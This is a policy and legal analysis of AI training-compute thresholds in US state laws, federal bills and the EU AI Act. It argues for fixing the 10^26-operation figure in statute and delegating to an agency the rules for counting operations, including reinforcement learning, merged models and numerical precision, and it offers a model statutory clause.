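# Fixing an AI Compute Threshold in Statute and Delegating How Operations Are Counted

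## Why a fixed compute number needs a counting rule

A training compute threshold is a number of computer operations set in an AI law. A developer that uses more operations than that to train a model takes on extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents. The usual American figure is 10^26. Training a modern model involves several kinds of computation, and the figure alone does not specify which of them count toward the total.

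Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the long first stage of training, where the model works through trillions of words of text. It then uses 2.25 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a scoring system grades the attempts. The total is 1.125 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If reinforcement learning isn't counted, the same model's total is 9 × 10^25, which is under the threshold. Reinforcement learning's 20% share of the total in this example is realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, gives about the same share for the later training stages of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

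A counting rule settles such cases by specifying which operations count towards the statutory number, which only the legislature can change, and how to count them. Erben and colleagues found that developers have no standard method for measuring training compute. A legislature could write a counting rule into the statute, but training methods change fast, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. The legislature could instead fix the number in the statute and let an agency decide how to count, but the agency might then be able to change which models meet the threshold without changing the number.

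### Operations and training compute

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, so technical papers usually use the term "floating-point operations", or FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) prefer the broader word "operations" because training could move to other number formats.

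Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, under a stated counting rule. People often confuse this amount with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, since chips in large training runs usually reach only 20% to 60% of their top speed.

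### How developers make a current model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model gains its general knowledge in pre-training, when it repeatedly predicts the next token across a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors.

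Everything after that is called post-training. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts. A grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, describes current models as the product of pre-training followed by reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant.

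Distillation spans these stages. The developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so the student benefits from computation done earlier on another model, possibly at another company.

For some years, the stages after pre-training added little to the compute count. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. The largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, used about 14%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 20% within a year of their paper, which Erben and colleagues admit they would not have predicted.

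### Estimating training compute with C = 6ND

For a language model there is a short formula that needs only the design and the amount of data:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for one token) and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting the operations per active parameter for a single token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies each active parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token.

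The backward pass then traces the error back through the model to find how each parameter should change. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or 4N per token, because each layer needs two calculations of roughly the forward pass's size. One finds how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs. Together, the forward and backward passes take 6N operations per token, and training repeats them for D tokens.

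Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took 3.5 × 10^23 operations, only about 1% of the pre-training figure.

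The formula leaves out some work, mainly the part that grows with the length of the training texts. When Erben and colleagues included it, their figure for Llama rose by about 6%, to 4.06 × 10^25. That difference is unimportant for most purposes, but it can determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. A model at 9.5 × 10^25 by the formula would be just above 10^26 with the same correction.

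Even this formula involves choices about what to count. One is to use active parameters for N rather than all of a model's parameters. Reinforcement learning raises another, because generating a rollout takes only forward passes, at 2N operations per token, and someone has to decide whether those operations count as training.

### Why legislatures chose training compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models would ideally measure capability or risk directly, but capability tests need a finished model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. A developer can estimate training compute at the planning stage from the size of the model and the amount of data, and can calculate it before anyone uses the model.

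Training compute also gives some indication of a model's capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. An outside party such as a cloud provider can check compute use without seeing trade secrets. Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A compute threshold is also fairly hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute without changing its methods will generally get a weaker model.

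The same authors call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability; the law-journal article cites research in which improved algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget roughly every nine months. Both papers therefore recommend using the threshold as a first filter to select models for closer examination. A filter can tolerate some error, but there must still be a definite answer to whether it covers a given model.

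### The number, the counting rule and the duties

Several laws now contain a fixed compute number. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) lists the main ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 and combine it with a revenue test of $500 million. Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The tenfold gap between the European and American figures greatly affects how many models exceed the threshold. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, and Rijo notes that far fewer are above 10^26.

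A law of this kind rests on three separate decisions, and arguments about "the threshold" often run them together.

The choice of the number is openly political. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules that start at 10^25 operations, for companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30, 2026 that such a threshold could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. Measurement can't settle this dispute because it is about how much of an industry to regulate and at whose expense, which is for legislatures to decide.

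A legislature can change the duties attached to a compute threshold without changing the number. Under SB 53, for example, a developer that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report, while one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a full safety framework, according to a California Assembly committee analysis of the bill.

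Much of the counting rule is technical, and writing it takes knowledge of chips and training methods that few legislators have. But people with that knowledge still disagree. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and because re-measuring a model after every round of fine-tuning is impractical. In 2025, Erben and colleagues proposed starting with all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. For the project described at the start, the first proposal gives 9 × 10^25 operations and the second gives 1.125 × 10^26. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, though the later one says that its authors do not each endorse every claim. The choice of rule therefore involves a judgment about what the number is for, and that judgment determines who has to comply.

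### The effective threshold

The effective threshold is the project size at which the law applies in practice, once the agency has applied the counting rule to the statutory number. If the rule counts a share *s* of a project's operations and the statutory number is *T*, the project crosses the line only when its total operations exceed *T*/*s*. For example, if *T* is 10^26, the rule counts only pre-training, and a developer uses 20% of its operations for reinforcement learning and the rest for pre-training, then *s* is 0.8 and the effective threshold is 1.25 × 10^26.

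Larger shifts are possible. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, which a developer then combines into one mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the agency adds up the operations for all ten, the combined model is at 10^26, and any further training puts it over the threshold. If the agency counts only the largest, the combined model is at 10^25, and the developer could use 10^27 operations in total before it reached the threshold. The choice of rule therefore changes the effective threshold by a factor of ten, even though the statute's figure stays at 10^26. They recommend counting only the largest model as the more practical default, while accepting that developers could use this rule to hide operations.

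Small differences in how operations are counted matter little, but large ones can matter for more than a year. Heim and Koessler doubt that measurement details matter much, since the compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the gap between 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26 closes in about two months, but a tenfold gap takes about twenty, long enough for a company to release several models. Some models also stay below the threshold despite this growth. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Some developers may also keep their training just below 10^26 on purpose, a worry among critics that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports, and a favourable counting rule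 would make that easier.

Delegating only the counting rule should address both problems while leaving the number to elected lawmakers. When a new training method appears, the agency can include it in the count without waiting for the legislature to amend the statute. When developers find a way to do the same work outside the count, the agency can revise the rule to cover it; Erben and colleagues warn that every fixed definition rewards designs that comply on paper but defeat its purpose. California already leaves the number to its Legislature. Its Department of Technology will report each year from 2027 on whether the definitions still fit, but the Legislature has to make any change (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

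The *T*/*s* arithmetic shows a weakness in this argument. An agency that adds reinforcement learning to a count that covered only pre-training lowers the effective threshold for the developer above from 1.25 × 10^26 to 10^26. The agency may be right to do this if developers now use reinforcement learning for what they used to do with pre-training. But an agency that wanted to regulate more companies could issue the same rule and give the same reason. For the delegation to work, the law has to let the agency update the count but stop it from using the count to choose how many developers the law covers.

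## Writing the statute: what to fix and what to delegate

None of the main American AI statutes reserves the compute threshold for the legislature while expressly letting an agency decide how operations are counted. California, New York and Illinois wrote both the threshold and the counting rule into their laws. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have let an agency reset the threshold. In the European Union, the Commission can amend the threshold through a binding act but has explained how to count operations only in non-binding guidelines.

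| Law or bill | Number | Who can change the number | Who can settle the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature | Statute lists some stages; no agency can add detail |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Legislature | Statute lists some stages; a state office has a general power to implement the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | General Assembly | Statute lists some stages; an agency can recommend changes |
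| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 until 2027 | State agency from 2027 | Nobody expressly |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 as a placeholder | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Non-binding recital and Commission guidelines |

### What the three state laws fix

The three state laws use almost the same words. Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This quantity "shall include" computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The project described in the first section used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training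 and 2.25 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, so its total of 1.125 × 10^26 is over the threshold in all three states.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the threshold number to the Legislature, but no California agency can make the remaining rules for counting operations. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that recognise federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to the state's, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. Developers and judges will therefore settle much of the counting rule. Each developer does its own count. If the attorney general disagrees with a large developer's count, the state can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and a judge then has to decide how broadly to read the word "include". The Act's only general rule of interpretation, that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes",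 probably favours a wider count.

New York went a little further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition and drops a separate trigger for distilled models in the 2025 version. It also authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office could rely on those words to issue a counting rule, but a developer could answer that the legislature had already defined the count, and that the only examples in the rulemaking section concern reporting and publication. Both readings are plausible, which leaves the office in a weak position to regulate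 some of the richest companies in the country.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and that it also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Some of its main duties, including the safety framework and the annual audit, start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the state's emergency management agency recommend updates in a yearly report from 2029. The engrossed version of the bill contained no general rulemaking power.

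An Illinois General Assembly amendment would have made a company that modifies another firm's frontier model the developer of the new version, if the company met the compute test itself. The enacted definition omits this wording, so it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another firm's model must add that firm's operations to its own.

### Laws that let an agency move the number

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would instead have fixed the cost figures in statute and let an agency set the compute figures from 2027. Until then, it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The state's Government Operations Agency would then have set both compute figures. An earlier version gave that job to a new Frontier Model Division,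 according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that the agency could have adjusted only the compute figures in an otherwise rigid definition.

Changing the threshold is a clumsy way to fix a problem with how operations are counted. Suppose a law counts only pre-training, and developers start doing more of their training through reinforcement learning. An agency that can change only the threshold might lower it from 10^26 to 8 × 10^25 operations to make up for the uncounted 20%. That would cover the developer in the running example, but also one that used 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and did no reinforcement learning. If the agency could instead change the count to include reinforcement learning, it would cover the first developer without covering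 the second.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, left both the threshold and the method of counting operations to the Commerce Department. It told Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Until Commerce did so, the trigger was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of training included fine-tuning. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule.

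That same month Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. It defined operations as the mathematical operations used for pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used for collecting and curating the data. The definition shows that an agency can write the core of a counting rule in a sentence. But such a rule can easily disappear. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the whole regulation and would not enforce it in the meantime.

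The EU oddly requires a formal procedure to change its compute threshold but leaves the details of the count to non-binding guidelines. Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations of "cumulative" training computation. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend that figure when technology makes it necessary, through a delegated act, a binding measure that the European Parliament or the Council can block. For the count, Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 supply the detail, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The non-binding count now has real consequences because the duties for general-purpose models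 have applied since August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Act contains one express power over counting methods. Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on "measurement and calculation methodologies" for the technical documentation that developers must keep, which includes the compute they used for training. A drafter would want a similar power for the threshold, but this one covers only the documentation.

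### Bills before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fix the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress would get expert advice and keep full control, but both chambers would have to vote each time training methods changed enough to require a new definition.

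Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority" to carry out the Act. Three rulemakings would have 180-day deadlines, including one on minimum requirements for safety frameworks. This general power to carry out the Act resembles New York's and would invite the same argument about whether it covers how operations are counted.

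The state definitions may not last. The sponsor's summary of the FRONTIER Act lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would displace, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would bar state laws that specifically regulate model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027 will lapse. But if Congress does replace the state laws with its own, federal administrative law will govern the delegation, and the delegation's exact wording will matter more than it does in the state laws.

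### Three ways to write the threshold

The simplest option is to apply the law to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, without saying how to count them. This was reasonable when everything after pre-training added about 1% to the total, but it is harder to defend at 20%. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run. A judge who looked to technical usage might well adopt that meaning and count only 9 × 10^25 operations for the developer in the running example, which is below the threshold, whatever the legislature intended.

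A list of included stages, as in the three state laws, avoids that result. It has the authority of a statute, and nobody can challenge it on the ground that an agency exceeded its powers. But legislators can list only the methods they know about. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to run an older model that writes some of the training text. The state laws count the "original training run", but those words don't clearly cover producing its data. The catch-all for "other material modifications" doesn't help much, since writing text does not modify a model. So the total is either 8 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26, and in California only a lawsuit or an amendment could settle which.

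The third option is for the statute to set the number and expressly authorize an agency to define how operations are counted. LawAI's paper notes that agencies can usually write more detailed rules than Congress, draw on deeper expertise and update their rules more easily, while statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are more likely to survive legal challenge. Many regulatory schemes therefore pair a statutory definition with a more detailed regulatory definition of the same term. The agency's definition can clarify the statutory one but generally can't override it.

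Export controls on supercomputers, which the same paper describes, show why the way operations are counted may need updating as well as the threshold. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the United States defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Then the measure itself became obsolete, which no new threshold could fix, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The Commerce Department replaced the measure in 2006 with one that counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and weights them by type of processor.

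An express power also has drawbacks. Developers have no settled rule until the agency writes one, and the agency may be slow, captured by industry or keen to regulate more of it. The list is probably good enough for a law meant to last two or three years, but it will almost certainly fall behind in a law meant to last ten. The better design for a longer-lasting law is to put the list in the statute as a starting point and let the agency replace it.

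### Binding rule or guidance

An agency can announce a counting method in a binding regulation or in guidance. Guidance is quicker because American agencies can generally publish it without the public consultation that a regulation needs, and the European Commission can revise its guidelines the same way. Guidance also suits matters that change every few months, such as how to estimate the operations of a new chip.

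Guidance doesn't settle whether a developer has broken the law. Suppose a developer follows agency guidance that leaves out some reinforcement learning and counts 9.8 × 10^25 operations. A court could still read the statute differently and hold that the developer should have filed a safety framework a year earlier. A developer that the guidance places above the threshold can also refuse to comply and dispute the count in court. Because a small difference in method can decide whether the law applies, both the agency and developers need binding rules. A regulation should therefore specify which stages to include and how to treat merged models and number formats. Worked examples and estimation tips can go in guidance.

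### Which agency

The laws and bills so far name very different bodies: a financial regulator in New York, an emergency management agency in Illinois, and the Energy and Commerce Departments in the two federal bills. None is an obvious choice to write a rule on counting operations in a data centre. Commerce has the most relevant experience because it drafted the 2024 reporting proposal and the Diffusion Rule. It also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory.

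An agency's motives matter as well as its expertise. An agency that enforces the duties may want them to cover more companies, or fewer if it is short of staff. Its funding can strengthen these motives. New York's office will divide its costs among large frontier developers, so a wider count would spread the costs over more companies without raising the office's total income. This is better than a flat fee per developer, which would reward the office for widening the count. A statute can also require the agency to consult a measurement body with no enforcement role, such as NIST, and to publish the advice it receives. The agency would then have to explain publicly any departure from that advice.

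### A stated purpose for the count

An agency can't choose a counting rule from technical facts alone. The first section compared two proposals, counting only pre-training and counting everything that updates the final model, and each is sensible for a different purpose. If the statute doesn't specify the threshold's purpose, the agency has to choose that purpose itself.

SB 53 lists useful criteria, although they guide only the Department of Technology's recommendations. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, to the extent that this fits the Act's purposes.

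These aims can conflict. The most complete count would include every operation that improved the model, but a developer may not know before it starts how much reinforcement learning it will do, and an outsider may find those operations hard to verify. The statute should therefore rank these aims. The link to capability should probably come first, because it is the reason legislatures chose training compute. The agency would then pursue that link only as far as simplicity and verifiability allow.

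### What federal courts would ask

Until 2024, a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view matters only as far as it persuades them. But the Court said that where Congress has expressly given an agency the authority to define a term, judges should identify the limits of that authority and check that the agency stayed within them and reasoned properly.

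LawAI's paper illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law defined "small electric motor" without settling every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy, which was responsible for efficiency standards for these motors, issued a definition covering those from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 the court upheld the rule under *Chevron*, finding the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a judge who found no delegation in the statute would compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and choose the better reading.

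A counting rule issued under a general power to implement an Act would risk the same treatment. The agency would argue that a model is "trained using" all the operations in reinforcement learning, and a developer would argue that rollouts are use of the model, not training. A judge with no background in the subject would have to choose between them. If the statute expressly lets the agency define which operations count, the judge has the narrower question of whether the rule is about which operations count.

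A delegation also has to satisfy the Constitution. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand over its power to legislate, but it can let an agency make rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. LawAI's paper noted that the Supreme Court might replace this easy test with a stricter one from Justice Neil Gorsuch, under which Congress makes the policy decisions and agencies only fill in details. The Court later declined to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the charges telecommunications companies pay to fund subsidised phone and internet service. The Court held, by six votes to three, that it was enough for the statute to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority.

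A grant of authority over counting should easily pass the current nondelegation test, because the number in the statute sets a firmer boundary than the Court required in *Consumers' Research*. Courts have also been lenient about technical definitions. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court said Congress need not give an agency any direction on how to define "country elevators", a class of grain store exempt from certain air-pollution rules. If a future Court adopted Gorsuch's stricter test, the agency could argue that Congress made the policy decision by choosing 10^26 and left only details. That argument would be weaker for a rule that shifts the effective threshold tenfold than for one on number formats.

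The major questions doctrine is the more serious risk. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), judges won't read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorised it. According to LawAI's paper, choosing which AI systems to regulate is plausibly such a matter. In the paper's example, Congress lets a Commerce bureau define the technical conditions for a licensing scheme, and the bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then a new kind of system reaches frontier capability with little compute, and the bureau adds a capability test to cover it. A court inclined towards deregulation might hold that even this broad grant did not clearly authorise the new test.

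The last constraint is the time rulemaking takes. To issue or amend a regulation, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish the final version, then wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. The steps before that wait take from several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. The largest training runs are growing about fourfold a year, so at that rate they would grow eightfold during an 18-month rulemaking, before the new count applied. Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause", and Commerce waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute or set a deadline, as the FRONTIER Act would for other rules. Cutting out public comment altogether would be a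 mistake, since developers know things about their training methods that the agency doesn't.

These are federal doctrines, and state courts apply their own. New York's highest court, for example, struck down a health agency's smoking restrictions in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. New York's office would have to show that a counting rule was a matter of detail.

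### Is a counting power safer than a power over the number?

For most counting rules, delegating the power to set them is legally safer than delegating the power to change the threshold, though the advantage is smaller than it first appears. Neither power has an advantage under *Loper Bright* if the statute grants it expressly. A power to change the threshold would probably also survive the present nondelegation test if the statute guided its use well. If the Court tightens that test, the counting power has more protection, because Congress would already have made the most political decision by setting the threshold. The counting power is also harder to challenge under the major questions doctrine, because a rule that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations is hard to present as a decision of national significance.

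The comparison reverses for large changes. In the first section's example of ten merged models, the choice of counting rule changes the total tenfold. An agency with power to change the threshold could point to statutory language that plainly allows a change of that size. An agency with power only over counting would be accused of using the counting rule to move the threshold, and a challenger would cite *UARG v. EPA* (2014), in which the Supreme Court refused to let an agency replace figures that Congress had written. The agency might still win, since it is unclear which operations to count for a merged model, but it would need to show that its answer followed from the purpose of the count.

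The agency's power to decide how operations are counted is least open to legal challenge when it makes routine technical updates and most open when a rule changes who has to comply. A legislature that wants to keep control of the threshold should welcome this, because it would most want a judge to look closely at rules that change who has to comply. However, an agency facing a major change in training methods may hesitate to act, or may have to ask for new legislation when delay would be most harmful.

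### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration of the third option, written for a federal statute. It doesn't come from any law or bill.

> (a) A covered model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations.
>
> (b) The Agency shall define by rule, after notice and comment, which operations count towards the number in subsection (a) and how a developer shall count or estimate them.
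>
> (c) The rule shall count computation that contributes materially to the capabilities of the finished model, at whatever stage and by whatever method the developer performs it. As far as that requirement permits, the rule shall allow a developer to determine before training whether subsection (a) will apply, and an independent party to verify the result.
>
> (d) The Agency may not change the number in subsection (a), directly or through the rule.
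>
> (e) A new or amended rule applies only to training that begins at least 90 days after its publication.
>
> (f) Whenever no rule under subsection (b) is in force, the developer shall count the operations used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The text in (a) uses "operations" rather than "floating-point operations" because a developer could argue that the narrower term leaves arithmetic in another number format outside the law.

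"Shall define by rule" in (b) requires the agency to act, so it can't leave the count vague, and makes the result binding. The words "which operations count" are the express delegation that courts respect under *Loper Bright*. "Count or estimate" covers developers that have no complete log of their operations. The agency can't use this power over operations to add a test based on capability or number of users. LawAI warns in its paper that a narrow grant like this may prove too inflexible if the technology changes course, a risk that a legislature has to accept if it keeps the number for itself.

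Subsection (c) supplies the intelligible principle. "Contributes materially" lets the agency ignore trivial amounts, and "finished model" excludes the operations that customers use after release. "At whatever stage and by whatever method" lets the rule cover techniques not yet invented. The subsection's second sentence borrows two criteria from SB 53, but the words "so far as this permits" make them secondary to capability.

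The first half of (d) only confirms what (a) already implies. The second half, "or through the rule", is meant to stop the agency from using the count to choose its own threshold, but it is difficult to apply as written. Almost any amendment to the rule moves the effective threshold a little, so a court would need a way to decide how much is too much, and a working statute would need further text to keep the count neutral.

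The delay in (e) protects developers who planned a training run under the old rule. It also gives anyone who has found a loophole another 90 days to start a run that uses it, so the delay shouldn't be much longer. Subsection (f) adapts a provision of SB 1047 that would have kept the original figures in force until the agency adopted its own. The phrase "whenever no such rule is in force" covers both the wait for the first rule and the gap left if a court strikes down a later one.

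## What counts as one operation: numerical precision and sparse models

An agency writing a counting rule must first define what counts as one operation. The model clause sets the threshold at 10^26 "operations", and two developers that do the same work can report very different totals if they interpret that word differently.

AI chips usually do a multiplication and the addition that follows it in a single step, called a multiply-add. The rule needs to state that this counts as two operations, because a developer that counted it as one would halve its total. Epoch AI counts it as two in its database of models, which matches the way chip makers report speed. Our World in Data's *AI training computation* and the formula C = 6ND follow the same convention. Precision and sparsity are harder to settle, because they can change a total by a factor of four or even eighteen and informed people disagree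 about how to count them.

### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number in a calculation. With 16 bits, a number can take about 65,000 different values. The 4-bit format in Nvidia's Blackwell chips can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. A chip spends much of its time moving numbers between memory and its arithmetic units, and numbers half as long take half as long to move. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Erben and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb that each halving of precision doubles the operations per second.

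The rule of thumb describes how engineers have tended to build chips, and it has exceptions. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that on two Blackwell products, 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit, but 6-bit runs no faster than 8-bit. Four-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit on one product and six times as fast on the other.

A model could not learn much if its software simply rounded every number to one of those few 4-bit values, so the software first rescales the numbers in blocks of 16. For each block, it chooses a scale factor that brings the largest number to about 6, then rounds each rescaled number to the nearest available value. The chip then multiplies the 4-bit numbers, uses the scale factors to restore the true size of the products and adds them up in 32 bits.

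### What precision developers train in

By September 2025, Nvidia described 8-bit training as widely adopted, and its researchers were testing 4-bit training. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, they trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit precision and compared it with an 8-bit version. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on coding (56.67 against 59.52) and slightly better on mathematics. Its prediction error stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of training and ended a little over 1.5% higher.

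Within a year, Nvidia had trained much larger models in 4-bit arithmetic, including one with 120 billion parameters (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026) and one with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). To estimate how much accuracy the larger model had lost to the lower precision, its developers took copies at three points in the run, switched them to 16-bit arithmetic and continued training for 74 billion tokens. On average, the copies' prediction error was less than 0.4% lower than that of the 4-bit run. This is weaker evidence than a full 16-bit run would give, because most of each copy's training was still in 4 bits.

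Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, did make full comparisons, though with smaller models and one trillion tokens. Their best 4-bit method finished within 1.2% of 16-bit training for a model with 8 billion parameters and within 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. But when they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of the network in 16 bits prevented this.

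A "4-bit" training run mixes levels of precision. The Nemotron models keep their final layers, and several other parts, in higher precision. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another mixture, in which the chip multiplies 4-bit parameters by 8-bit inputs. Most of the public evidence comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in the result because it sells chips with 4-bit circuits. But the trend is clear enough that an agency writing a rule now should expect large amounts of 4-bit training.

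### Counting equally or weighting by bits

The simpler rule counts every operation once, whatever its precision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". Erben and colleagues recommend the same, and Our World in Data applies no multiplier for precision either.

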